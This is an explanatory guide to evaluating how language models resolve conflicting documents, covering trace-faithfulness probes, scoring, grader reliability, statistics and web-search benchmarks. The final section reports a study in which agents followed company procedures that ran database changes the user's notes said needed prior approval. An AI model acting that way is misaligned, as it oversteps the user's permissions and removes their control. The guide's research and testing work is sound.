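For Llama, the general method produced more than half of each gain, so much of the improvement may have come from relying more on the documents rather than weighing them more evenly. The steering direction also came from single-document states rather than the conflict probes. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models use the conflict signal that the probes found.

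Information can be present in hidden states without affecting the answer. A probe might learn to detect whether a ferry file contains the word "audited", even if the model gives the same total with and without it. The researcher trains the probe to find this difference, but the rest of the network may not respond to it.

Jia and Mu tested whether information that can be read from a model's hidden states can also be used to control its behavior. Their probes could predict from Gemma 2 9B's hidden states whether it would ignore, correct or follow an altered step. But adding one direction from the probes to those states did not change which of the three it did in 11,556 attempts. Using eight directions at the strongest setting changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error. The failures may mean that the model did not use the information the probes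 detected, or that adding a fixed direction was too crude a method.

*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a conflict in the input from one that is active at a particular step of the reasoning. Tang and colleagues tested three models that process both images and text (Llama-3.2V-11B-cot, R1-Onevision-7B and Ocean-R1-7B) on inputs that all contained a conflict. An active conflict appeared in 78% to 90% of the traces, depending on the model. A language model identified these conflicts from the written text, so the remaining traces may have involved conflicts that the models did not write down. Tang and colleagues also found it much easier to steer a model towards the source it already preferred than towards the other one.

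A test of whether a model uses hidden information is better when the tester predicts the answer beforehand. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced the hidden states for one fact in the prompt with those from a prompt containing a different fact, and the final answer changed as predicted in 83% of cases. For the ferry file, a tester could take the hidden states at "134,000" in version D, insert them at "125,000" in version A, and allow the model to reply only with a number. An answer of 421,000 would show that the table can determine the answer without a written sum.

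### When the task is too hard to do without writing

Defenders of traces can reply that many of these failures come from easy questions. A model that can add three numbers in its hidden states does not need to write the sum, so changing the written sum may not change its answer. If a task is too hard to do in the hidden states, the model has to write intermediate results and use them, so the trace contains part of the computation.

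Jia and Mu found this pattern in Gemma 2 9B. An altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics problems, where the model's accuracy was 86.5%, and in 40.9% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where its accuracy was 57.9%. The kind of alteration does not explain the difference, because changing numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of continuations on a harder arithmetic task. A model is also more likely to make its own mistakes on hard questions, but the continuations with wrong answers reused more of the inserted words, which suggests that the altered steps caused many of the errors.

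Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar difference in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They predicted the final answer at successive points in each trace by using a probe, by forcing the model to answer, and by having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the trace so far. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recalled knowledge, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the written text revealed the answer. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

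The mismatch is the difference between how fast the probe of the model's hidden states and the reader of its written trace improved, so 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond, so its written text still lagged well behind its hidden states on GPQA Diamond's harder questions.

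Difficulty does not always make a trace more informative. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup task, replacing the hidden states at a written step had about the same effect on Qwen3-4B whether the chain had two links or six. For the weaker Qwen3-1.7B, the share of steps where the replacement changed the answer as predicted fell from 68.4% with two links to 29.7% with six. The small DeepSeek reasoning model that Jia and Mu tested followed altered steps less often, and how often it did so was less strongly related to difficulty. This does not necessarily mean it relied less on its trace, because a model that has learned to check its work can rely on its trace and still recover from an error in it.

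The three-route ferry table is therefore probably too easy for testing a capable model's written reasoning. The author could replace it with a table of forty routes, monthly figures and a rule for passengers who change boats. The tester should first give the model only the table, with thinking off, ask for just a number, and keep the items the model usually gets wrong. If the model answers these correctly with thinking on, it probably needed to write something, and altering individual steps can show which of them it used.

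Users cannot cut or alter the traces of models whose raw traces are hidden, such as Claude Fable 5.2. They can still compare the model's answers at low and high effort on harder versions of A and D. If the model gets both files right only at high effort, the extra reasoning helped, but users cannot tell from this comparison which written steps produced the answer.

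## Scoring the responses and calculating what they show

After a model has answered every version of the ferry file, the tester has to mark each answer right or wrong and sort the wrong ones by likely cause. In version B, the routes add up to 412,000, but the last document gives the total as 421,000. A model that answers 421,000 has probably copied that total, while one that answers 415,000 has probably added the routes incorrectly.

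### Sorting the replies

The tester records which answer each reply gives and whether it flags the conflict. These need separate marks because a reply can give the right total and also warn that another document gives a different one. These are the marks for some possible replies to version B.

| Reply | Answer | Flags the conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| "412,000" | Right | No |
| "412,000. The press summary has 421,000, but the routes don't add up to that." | Right | Yes |
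| "421,000" | Prominent wrong answer | No |
| "Between 412,000 and 421,000" | Both reported | No |
| "The documents give 412,000 and 421,000, which can't both be right." | Both reported | Yes |
| "I can't give a total." | Abstained | No |
| "415,000" | Other | No |

If the author deletes the route table, the fifth reply becomes the right one, so each version needs its own key.

A false flag is a report of a conflict in documents that agree. To count false flags, the tester changes the press summary to 412,000 and runs the file again. Youden's J, a standard measure for medical tests, combines the two results:

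J = share of conflicting files flagged + share of consistent files not flagged − 1.

A model that flags 80% of the conflicting files and 5% of the consistent ones has a J of 0.75. A model that flags every file gets 0, as does one that flags none.

### Fixed formats and free text

When a model must give a single answer, a program can mark it, but someone still has to decide what counts as an answer. In the tax study by Sadowski and Chudziak, which allowed only a number or "null", Qwen3.7-Plus replied "$0" in 47% of the cases with a missing fact. The researchers counted this as an answer, since some people do owe no tax. If they had counted it as abstaining, the model's abstention rate on those cases would have been about 74% instead of 27%.

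Exact matching can also score answers wrongly. The tax study's 10% tolerance would accept both ferry totals, because they differ by only about 2%. The program that Islam and colleagues used took the last permitted label in each reply, so it would have scored "True, not Indeterminate" as "Indeterminate".

Free-text answers show whether a model flagged the conflict or gave both totals, but they take longer to mark. The tester can let the model write freely but ask it to end with a line that contains only a total or the words "not settled". A program then marks the last line, and a grader reads the rest. Because offering "not settled" as an answer hints that something may be wrong, the tester should also run some files with the plain question.

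### Checking the grader

The grader can be a person or another language model, and should not be told which model wrote a reply or whether the item was aligned. Before relying on a model grader, the tester has two people label a sample of replies independently, settles their disagreements, and compares the grader's labels with theirs.

Percentage agreement can look good by chance, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

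κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept using the labels as often as before. Suppose people find a flag in 3 of 100 replies, the grader finds one in 4, and they agree on only one of these. They still agree on 95 replies, because 94 have no flag according to either. Chance agreement is 93.2%, so kappa is only 0.26.

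*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement and two other measures instead of kappa because one label dominated its checks. One of the other two, PABAK, is 2p_o − 1 when there are two labels, which gives 0.90 in this example. That figure overstates the performance of a grader that missed two of the three real flags. It is better to collect more replies that contain flags and to report the grader's accuracy separately for replies with and without flags.

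A grader that does well on one task may do badly on another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model graders with human labels. On MT-Bench, where people had chosen the better of two replies, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.47. On JudgeBench, where one reply is objectively correct, Opus had 0.88 and Llama had 0.28. A consistent grader may also be biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B nearly always repeated their verdicts when asked again, but each favoured replies in a particular position.

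If the grader's error rates are known, the tester can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

θ = (p + q_0 − 1) / (q_0 + q_1 − 1),

where p is the share of replies the grader accepts, q_1 the share of right replies it accepts, q_0 the share of wrong replies it rejects, and θ the estimated true accuracy. The denominator is the grader's own J. If a grader accepts 90% of right replies and rejects 70% of wrong ones, a raw score of 66% becomes (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 60%. The correction has a cost. If people have labelled 100 right and 100 wrong replies to estimate those rates, the corrected score is uncertain by about 8 points either way, however many replies the grader then marks.

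Grading errors also distort the comparison between aligned and misaligned items. If this grader has the same error rates on both kinds, the measured difference in accuracy is 0.60 times the true one, so a true difference of 32 points looks like 19 and the model seems to copy less than it does. The error rates may also depend on which model wrote the replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that when Gemma 4 31B graded answers to biology questions, its J was 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler shows that using one correction for two models can make the worse one look better. The human-labelled sample should therefore include replies from every model and setting, and from both aligned and misaligned items.

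### Estimating how often the model copies

Suppose for now that every reply gives a single total. On each item, the model resolves the conflict with probability r and otherwise copies the prominent statement. When it tries to resolve, it makes a mistake with probability e. Copying gives the right answer on aligned items and the wrong one on misaligned items, so

aligned accuracy = r(1 − e) + (1 − r),

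misaligned accuracy = r(1 − e).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 1 − r, the share of items on which the model copies.

A model with r = 0.4 that makes no other mistakes gets 100% of aligned items right and 40% of misaligned ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would score 70%, although it resolves only 40% of the conflicts. If nine items in ten were aligned, it would score 94%, and a model that always copied would score 90%.

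The following numbers are invented. A tester runs 200 pairs of files, each with an aligned and a misaligned version, and half of the pairs have 412,000 as the right answer.

| | Right when misaligned | Wrong when misaligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when aligned | 118 | 70 | 188 |
| Wrong when aligned | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

1. Aligned accuracy is 188/200 = 0.94, and misaligned accuracy is 124/200 = 0.62.
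2. The gap is 0.94 − 0.62 = 0.32, so r = 1 − 0.32 = 0.68.
3. Since r(1 − e) = 0.62, e = 1 − 0.62/0.68, or about 0.09.
4. The uncertainty of the gap depends on the pairs where the two results differ. These are 70/200 = 0.35 of the pairs in one direction and 6/200 = 0.03 in the other. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give the variance for such paired results, which is here (0.35 + 0.03 − 0.32²) / 200 = 0.00139.
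5. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.037. The 95% interval is 0.32 ± 1.96 × 0.037, or about 0.25 to 0.39, which puts r between 0.61 and 0.75.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts to check whether the cue has any effect. Its statistic is (70 − 6)² / (70 + 6) = 53.9. If the cue had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 53.9 shows that the cue affects this model's answers.

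Treating the two accuracies as independent would have given almost the same standard error, 0.038, because success on one version of an item was only weakly related to success on the other. Pairing matters more when two sets of results mostly agree. In an example by Kübler and colleagues, two versions of a model are each right about half the time, and their results differ on a tenth of the questions. Ignoring the pairing there would make the standard error about 2.2 times too large. Results from running the same files with thinking on and off may well be closer to that example.

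### When the model doesn't simply copy

The value of 0.68 rests on the assumption that the model always copies when it doesn't resolve. Psychologists have long dealt with a similar problem in the Stroop task, where people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. Reading the word gives the right answer if "red" is printed in red and the wrong one if it is printed in blue. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, describes how Larry Jacoby estimated the contributions of automatic and controlled processes by comparing conditions where they lead to the same answer with conditions where they lead to different ones.

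*Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation*, a study of how people judge what someone else can see, uses a version of this method that fits the ferry test. In the terms used here,

c = aligned accuracy − share of misaligned items wrong,

g = share of misaligned items wrong / (1 − c),

where c is the share of items that the model resolves correctly, and g is how often it picks the prominent total on the others. The rest of the time it picks the less prominent one. For the invented data, c = 0.94 − 0.38 = 0.56 and g = 0.38/0.44 = 0.86.

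So the same counts can mean that the model resolves 68% of the items, with some mistakes, or 56%. The difference comes from the 12 wrong answers on aligned items, which the first calculation treats as failed attempts to resolve the conflict and the second as choices of the less prominent total. If the tester has recorded the answers themselves, they may show which calculation is right. Failed additions should mostly produce numbers that no document contains, such as 415,000, so if all 12 answers are the less prominent total, the second calculation fits better.

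The simple estimate can fail badly when a model guesses. A model that picks one of the two totals at random is right half the time on both kinds of item, so the gap is zero. The first calculation then gives r = 1 and e = 0.5, as if the model tried to resolve every conflict and failed at half of them. The second correctly gives c = 0. A model that always copies the annual report produces the same figures in the crossed design with versions A to D. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if accuracy on misaligned items is high.

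The files without a route table provide a direct measurement of g, because they leave the model nothing to resolve. Suppose the invented model gives the last total in 172 of 200 such files and the other total in 28. Then g is 0.86, which supports the second calculation. In general,

r = 1 − gap / (2g − 1),

which gives 0.68 if g is 1 and 0.56 if g is 0.86. The formula is useless when g is close to 0.5, since a model that guesses leaves no gap to measure. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way when the table is missing as when it fails to use it. A model that copies in the full file might abstain once the table is gone, and its g would then describe only the few replies that still give a total.

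The calculation needs a separate share for abstentions and replies that give both totals. If the model abstains on 10% of aligned items and 10% of misaligned items, and otherwise behaves as in the first calculation, a gap of 0.32 still means that it copies on 32% of items. But it tries to resolve the contradiction on only 58% of items, not 68%.

Jacoby's method also assumes that the two processes operate independently, and that each works the same way in both conditions. Critics found that the two estimates were correlated, but Jacoby and a colleague replied that averaging over people or items can create such a correlation. A tester can check the independence assumption by changing something that should affect only one process. According to Balota, a review of 20 memory studies found that changes such as dividing people's attention shifted the estimate for deliberate recollection by 0.24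 on average, and the estimate for automatic familiarity by 0.002. In the route test, lengthening the table should lower c and leave g unchanged. If both change, the calculation has not separated the two processes.

A cue may also help a model to use the evidence, in which case the gap overstates copying. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to tell an original machine-learning research proposal from a version with an inserted flaw. Many were right only when the original came first. This could reflect a preference for the first option, but the more capable models had recognised the flaw in over 86% of the cases where they succeeded in only one order (92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6). The invented model could likewise have used the evidence in some of the 70 pairs it got right only when aligned. The tester should read the replies to those pairs and count how many mention the route table.

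Finally, a gap measured with one template for presenting the documents does not reliably predict the gap with another. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that the effect of document order on Gemma 4 varied at least fivefold depending on the wording of the headings and how closely the two texts repeated each other.

A single average can also hide differences between kinds of item. A model that resolved all the three-route tables and none of the forty-route ones would get a middling r. *TreeBUGS* (Heck, Arnold and Arnold, 2017) presents software that lets such probabilities vary between participants in a psychology experiment, and similar models could let them vary between items. For most tests, reporting results separately for easy and hard items is enough.

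### Repeated runs, related items and many comparisons

The results on the 200 invented pairs can't show whether the model always resolves the same 68% of items or has a 68% chance of resolving each one. Under the first calculation, a model that always resolves the same items would get between 113 and 124 pairs right in both versions, and a model with a 68% chance on every item would get about 117. The observed 118 is consistent with both. Running each file five times would distinguish the two possibilities.

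Running 200 pairs five times still gives a sample of only 200 pairs, so the tester should average each file's runs before calculating the gap and its uncertainty across pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which questions of every difficulty are equally common. In that example, running each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the score, but no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

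Setting the temperature to 0 does not replace repeated runs, because it hides how close the model was to giving a different answer. Miller shows that it can also increase the uncertainty of the average. Answers can still change at temperature 0, since rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing. Kübler and colleagues cite differences of up to 9% in the accuracy of reasoning models between set-ups that should have been equivalent.

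Items that share material are a more common problem. Suppose the 200 pairs came from 50 company stories, four from each. If the four pairs from a story always gave the same result, there would in effect be only 50 independent pairs, and the interval for the gap would widen from 0.25–0.39 to about 0.17–0.47. Real items usually fall between full independence and identical results. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The 108 contradictory tax cases came from only 59 original cases, with up to five from the same original.

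One remedy is to draw 50 whole stories at random from the original 50, with replacement, recalculate the gap, and repeat this several thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way, keeping the paraphrases of each together. It also compares two sets of replies from the same model, which have no true difference between them. If a tester runs this comparison and often finds a difference, the intervals are too narrow.

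The usual formula for the standard error is unreliable when a result is close to 0% or 100%. For a model that gets 0 of 40 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval, which Islam and colleagues used, runs from 0% to 9%.

Testing many cues makes a false discovery more likely. If ten cues have no effect and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 40%. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the results by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. The smallest must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. If the smallest p-value were 0.03, no cue would pass. *evalci* (2026) describes a program that applies this correction to every comparison in a study, not just those the researcher wants to report. The program can also calculate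 in advance how many items a test needs.

With 200 pairs in each mode, and if results in the two modes are unrelated, the difference between the gap with thinking on and the gap with thinking off is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Halving that uncertainty would require about 800 pairs in each mode.

### Reading the results

No single score identifies how a model handled the conflicts, but some combinations narrow the possibilities.

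| Result | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| High aligned accuracy, low misaligned accuracy | The model often follows the tested cue | Whether its wrong answers are the prominent total |
| High accuracy on both, and the answer changes with the third route | The model uses the decisive evidence | Harder tables and other cues |
| About 50% on both | Guessing, or copying because of a cue that the test did not vary | Whether it gets both A and D right |
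| Low accuracy on both, with totals that no document contains | Failed calculations | Accuracy on the route table alone |
| Right answers that survive deletion of the decisive evidence | Memory, another clue in the file, or a lucky cue | The question without any documents |
| Flags on almost every file | A habit of reporting conflicts | False flags on consistent files |
| Flags only when asked to check | The model can find the conflict but does not look for it or mention it unasked | A free-text field beside the answer |
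| Abstentions when the route table is present | Caution, or failure to connect the table with the totals | Abstentions on consistent files |

Many published comparisons lack even basic statistics. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that statistical testing was rare, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the share that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests as 16%. A reader who meets the claim that a model "resolves contradictions" can ask:

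- Which model was it, and with what thinking setting, prompt and tools?
- Do the documents contain evidence that settles each conflict, and did people confirm this without seeing the key?
- Does the study report aligned and misaligned items separately?
- Does the answer change when the decisive evidence changes, and does the model stop giving a single answer when that evidence is gone?
- Could the model have marked a conflict as unsettled, and how often did it do so on documents that agree?
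- If a model graded the replies, how often did it agree with people on each kind of reply?
- Do the intervals allow for repeated runs and related items?
- How many models, cues and prompts did the researchers try, and do they report them all?

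## Testing on real sources and live search

In the ferry file, the totals differ by a known amount, a note explains what the route table covers, and the author knows which document is wrong. Real documents seldom meet any of these conditions, so a model that resolves every ferry item may still do badly on the pages that a search engine returns.

### What constructed conflicts leave out

Real sources copy one another. If five news sites report 421,000 passengers, they may all have taken the figure from one press release without citing it. Real disagreement can also be vague. "Well over 400,000", for example, is compatible with both ferry totals. Many pages have no date, or only the date of their last update.

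Sources may also define a word differently. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about which two countries share the longest continuous border. The answer key gives Kazakhstan and Russia. GPT-5 answered Canada and the United States, but it counted the separate stretch along Alaska. Both answers appear on the web, and the choice between them depends on the word "continuous".

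English Wikipedia contradicts itself even though it is closely edited. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 single facts from it at random for *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. Their program, CLAIRE, searched the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions and flagged 44 of the facts. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the 700. They call this a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some, but the 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, so the true rate could be lower than 3.3%.

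Such contradictions also affect the answer keys of tests built on Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found evidence contradicting 7.3% of the claims that FEVEROUS, a fact-checking test, marks as supported. In one case, an article says that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere gives the date as 1492, the year of his birth, so an editor may have entered the wrong date. A model that relied on the table would lose marks even though it read the table correctly.

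The researchers also built a dataset called WikiCollide, with 955 facts that people labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia. Of the 331 inconsistent facts, 54.7% involve numbers, and in 42% of those cases the numbers, often years, differ by exactly one. The best automatic system had an AUC of only 0.751. The "consistent" labels are less certain than the "inconsistent" ones because nobody can check a fact against all of Wikipedia. Annotators read an average of 21 passages before labelling a fact consistent.

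### Where the answer key comes from

When real sources conflict, the tester can look for an original record, such as the ferry company's audited accounts. That record may show that 412,000 is correct even if the pages given to the model contain no reason to prefer it. In that case, a model that replies "these pages disagree" has read them correctly. The tester therefore needs two answer keys, one for the true answer and one for what the supplied pages support.

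Some facts change too often for a fixed answer key. *LiveSearch* (2026), a test of financial questions, stores each answer as a program that recalculates it. For example, one question is about the latest closing price of Beijing Automotive's shares, and the right answer for 14 September is wrong on the next two dates tested. When a question has no agreed answer, the key can list each position and the pages that support it.

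Testers also lose most of their control over prominence cues when they use real sources. They can't edit one number on the live web or decide which page a search engine puts first. They can regain some control by saving the pages, labeling the answer on each one, and reporting accuracy separately according to whether the first, last and most common answers are right. They can also shuffle the saved pages to test the effect of order. The results are still weaker evidence than those from the crossed ferry files, because questions on which most pages are wrong may be harder for other reasons.

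### Mapping a disagreement

*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses the approach of listing positions. Its test, ConfRAG, has 1,814 questions, such as whether to avoid dairy products when you have a cold. Each question comes with an average of 9.58 web pages of about 2,000 words. GPT-4o extracted an answer and reasons from each page and grouped the pages by answer, and two people checked every question. Explicit contradictions appeared in 57.2% of the questions.

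The model must group the pages by the answer they give, state each answer, and give the reasons for it. The score for grouping is normalised mutual information, which is 1 if the model's groups match the answer key exactly and near 0 if they are unrelated to it. A grouping that omits a page or uses one twice scores 0. The other two scores measure how many of the key's answers and reasons the model found. In the experiment, each model received five of the pages and was told how many groups to form.

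| | Grouping | Answers found | Reasons found | Valid groupings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.157 | 76.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.459 | 0.362 | 0.114 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.373 | 0.368 | 0.133 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.178 | 0.331 | 0.105 | 48.9 |
| People (150 questions) | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.275 | 100 |

The figures from Yuan and colleagues suggest that format matters a good deal for grouping, although they attribute the gap between models and people to reasoning rather than format. If the averages include zeros for invalid groupings, as the scoring rules imply, GPT-4.1's valid groupings averaged about 0.61, much closer to the human score. The other two scores depend on keywords, so a correct paraphrase can score zero. This may be why even people found only about half of the answers.

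ConfRAG also leaves out some of the difficulty of real sources. It excludes pages that seemed to support several conflicting answers, which removes much of the vague disagreement. A model that is given the number of groups doesn't have to detect that the pages disagree. Models also don't have to judge which answer is better supported, so one could get full marks for presenting a medical consensus and a myth as equally credible. Six of the seven models tested have no thinking mode, and the seventh, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is nearly two years old.

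### Several kinds of conflict at once

A single search can return pages about two people with the same name, a page with an error and a page about something else. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions with passages that imitate this mixture. In the paper's example, a question about Michael Jordan's birth year has two right answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, while a false passage gives 1998. Each question has one to three right answers, each supported by one to three passages, along with up to two false passages and up to two irrelevant ones.

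A reply counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no false one. With all the passages in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered 32.6% of questions correctly, GPT-4o mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B 20.6%.

These low scores are hard to interpret. The researchers made the false passages by replacing the right answer in a retrieved text, so, as in other datasets built this way, the passages may contain nothing that shows which version is false. A right answer has fewer than two supporting passages on average, so a false one can have as much support. In a further experiment with one passage for each of two right answers, Llama's accuracy fell by 46% when the researchers raised the number of false passages from one to three. A careful person who treated the passages as independent reports might have made the same mistake.

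### Questions selected because models failed

SealQA, by Pham and colleagues, consists of questions for which real search results are conflicting or unhelpful. One question asks for the most recent award that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together. The answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, but most pages mention the 2018 Turing Award. The most common answer is wrong and a later event determines the correct one, much as in a misaligned ferry item.

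The main set, SEAL-0, has 111 questions. To select them, the researchers ran GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both and Llama 4 Scout on each candidate question, with and without web search. They kept only questions that every model failed in all of 10 to 15 attempts. These models therefore score 0% by design, and that score doesn't measure how often they fail on ordinary questions. Similar models probably share some of their weaknesses, so the selection may lower their scores too.

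Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose 10 of 500 draft questions have wrong keys. Models will nearly always be marked wrong on those 10. If the filter keeps them along with 100 questions with correct keys, wrong keys make up about 9% of the final set instead of 2%. At least two reviewers and an expert checked every SealQA question, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

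GPT-5 answered 15.3% of SEAL-0 questions correctly without search and 43.2% with it. Search raised GPT-5 mini's score from 6.3% to 41.4%. With search, the two models were two questions apart, so the pages they found seem to have mattered more than the difference in model size.

More reasoning did not reliably help. These are the scores with search at three effort levels, with the number of right answers in brackets.

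| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.8% (2) | 2.7% (3) | 1.8% (2) |
| o4-mini | 6.3% (7) | 5.4% (6) | 4.5% (5) |
| o3 | 11.7% (13) | 17.1% (19) | 14.4% (16) |

Pham and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning amplifies misleading material. That could be true, but o4-mini got only two fewer questions right with more effort, and o3's scores differ by at most six questions. These results rule out a large benefit from more reasoning effort for these models, but they don't establish that it does harm.

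SEAL-HARD, a larger set of 254 questions that includes SEAL-0, provides stronger evidence that misleading pages do harm. DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4% correctly from memory, but only 11.0% when the researchers put Google results in its prompt. On questions about facts that never change, its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. However, not all of the 254 questions test conflict, because judging by the published percentages, the search results for about 110 of them contained no right answer.

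### The same questions with saved pages

For a variant called LongSeal, Pham and colleagues paired each SEAL-HARD question with one page that states or implies the answer and mixed that page with 12, 20 or 30 others that look relevant but don't help. When the useful page came first, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 32.7% with 12 other pages to 29.9% with 20 and 29.5% with 30. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% to 6.3% and then 3.9%. Moving the useful page made little difference to GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy.

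The researchers then removed all the misleading pages, and GPT-4.1 still answered only 48.0% of the questions correctly and o3-mini 56.7%. Many of the questions require counting, reading a table or spotting a false assumption, and a model can fail at these even when it is given the right page. Any test on real pages needs this control, which is the same as running a model on the ferry company's route table alone.

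### Scores from 2026

Newer search agents do much better on SEAL-0. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight models to search in many steps. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 61.3% and the 27-billion-parameter model scored 65.8%, though the researchers note that some other systems they compared scored higher on the benchmarks they used. *Seer* (2026) describes a program that guides an agent's search. The program raised the score of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from 31.5% to 40.5%. In *EvoSkill* (2026), adding automatically written search instructions raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 26.6% to 38.7%.

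The differences probably reflect how long each agent searches and whether it checks its work, since a 9-billion-parameter model is unlikely to weigh evidence better than Opus 4.5. The Bathys models verified their own search histories and tried again under certain conditions. During training, the researchers marked it as a fault when a model settled too early on a plausible candidate. The EvoSkill instructions require the agent to consider other meanings of the search terms and check several sources before it answers.

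Another problem is that the SealQA questions have been public since 2025, and Pham and colleagues say they can't stop agents from finding the dataset online. Chen and colleagues used a guard against agents copying answers from it, but a 2026 score from a system without such a guard could include copied answers.

*LiveSearch* asks agents to find exact financial values on the open web, a task that may not involve conflicting pages. For more recent models, it reports scores of 76.7% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 76.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 74.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores show how well current agents search, but they are much weaker evidence of how agents handle contradictions.

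### Reasoning better or finding more

If the author deletes the route table from the ferry file, a model can't determine which total is right by reasoning alone. An agent with a search engine might find the right total in the port authority's passenger records. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model can resolve conflicts by reasoning. To measure search and reasoning separately, a tester can run the same questions under three conditions.

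| Condition | What the model has | What can improve on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed documents | Saved pages in the prompt | – |
| Fixed documents with tools | The same pages, a calculator, and a program that searches within them | Arithmetic and finding passages |
| Open search | The same pages, the tools and a live search engine | New evidence |

The right response can differ between conditions. When the route table is missing, the correct answer is "the documents do not settle this" in the first two conditions and whichever total the port's records support in the third. A tester who used the same answer key for all three conditions would mark either the honest reply or the successful search as wrong.

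An agent that searches also takes more steps and has more chances to revise its answer, so new evidence may not explain all of its success. To check, the tester can save every page the agent opened and give those pages to the same model in a fresh prompt without tools. If the model failed with the original pages but answers correctly with the saved ones, the new pages explain the improvement. If it still fails, the agent may have benefited from the way it worked through the pages. Either conclusion requires several runs.

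Pham and colleagues made a related comparison with five researchers, who averaged 38.8% on 50 SEAL-HARD questions with unlimited use of Google. The researchers then received five pages per question, one with the right answer and four with conflicting or misleading information, and averaged 50.4%. Finding the right page was evidently part of the difficulty, but some of the gain may have come from practice, because the researchers had just tried the same questions.

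Live search adds variation because results differ between search engines and from day to day. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) isolates the effect of the search provider by running one agent on 100 SEAL-HARD questions with three providers on the same day, using the same prompt, tools and page-reading program. As the title indicates, two providers can lead to similar accuracy through different evidence. Testers should therefore record which pages an agent saw as well as its answer.

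An agent also has to decide whether to search. On the border question, GPT-5's displayed reasoning described the answer as a stable fact that it didn't need to look up. A test of open search should count such cases separately, because a model that never opened a page had no document conflict to resolve.

### When an agent's notes contradict its instructions

Agents also meet contradictions in material their own software supplies. Many keep notes about a user from earlier sessions and load written procedures from a company. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested what happens when the notes and procedures disagree. In one of the 52 scenarios, the user's software always goes to one server address according to the notes, but the procedure requires another. The user only asks the agent to start the deployment. Pandey treats both sources as equally legitimate and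 records which one the agent follows.

Across 1,383 runs, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes followed the procedure and sometimes the notes. The models differed most on permissions, for example when a procedure included a database change that, according to the notes, the user had to approve first. Llama 3.3 70B followed the procedure in 97% of the permission runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 28%. When Pandey added a general rule that procedures take precedence, GPT-OSS-20B's figure rose to 90%, even though the rule didn't mention permissions.

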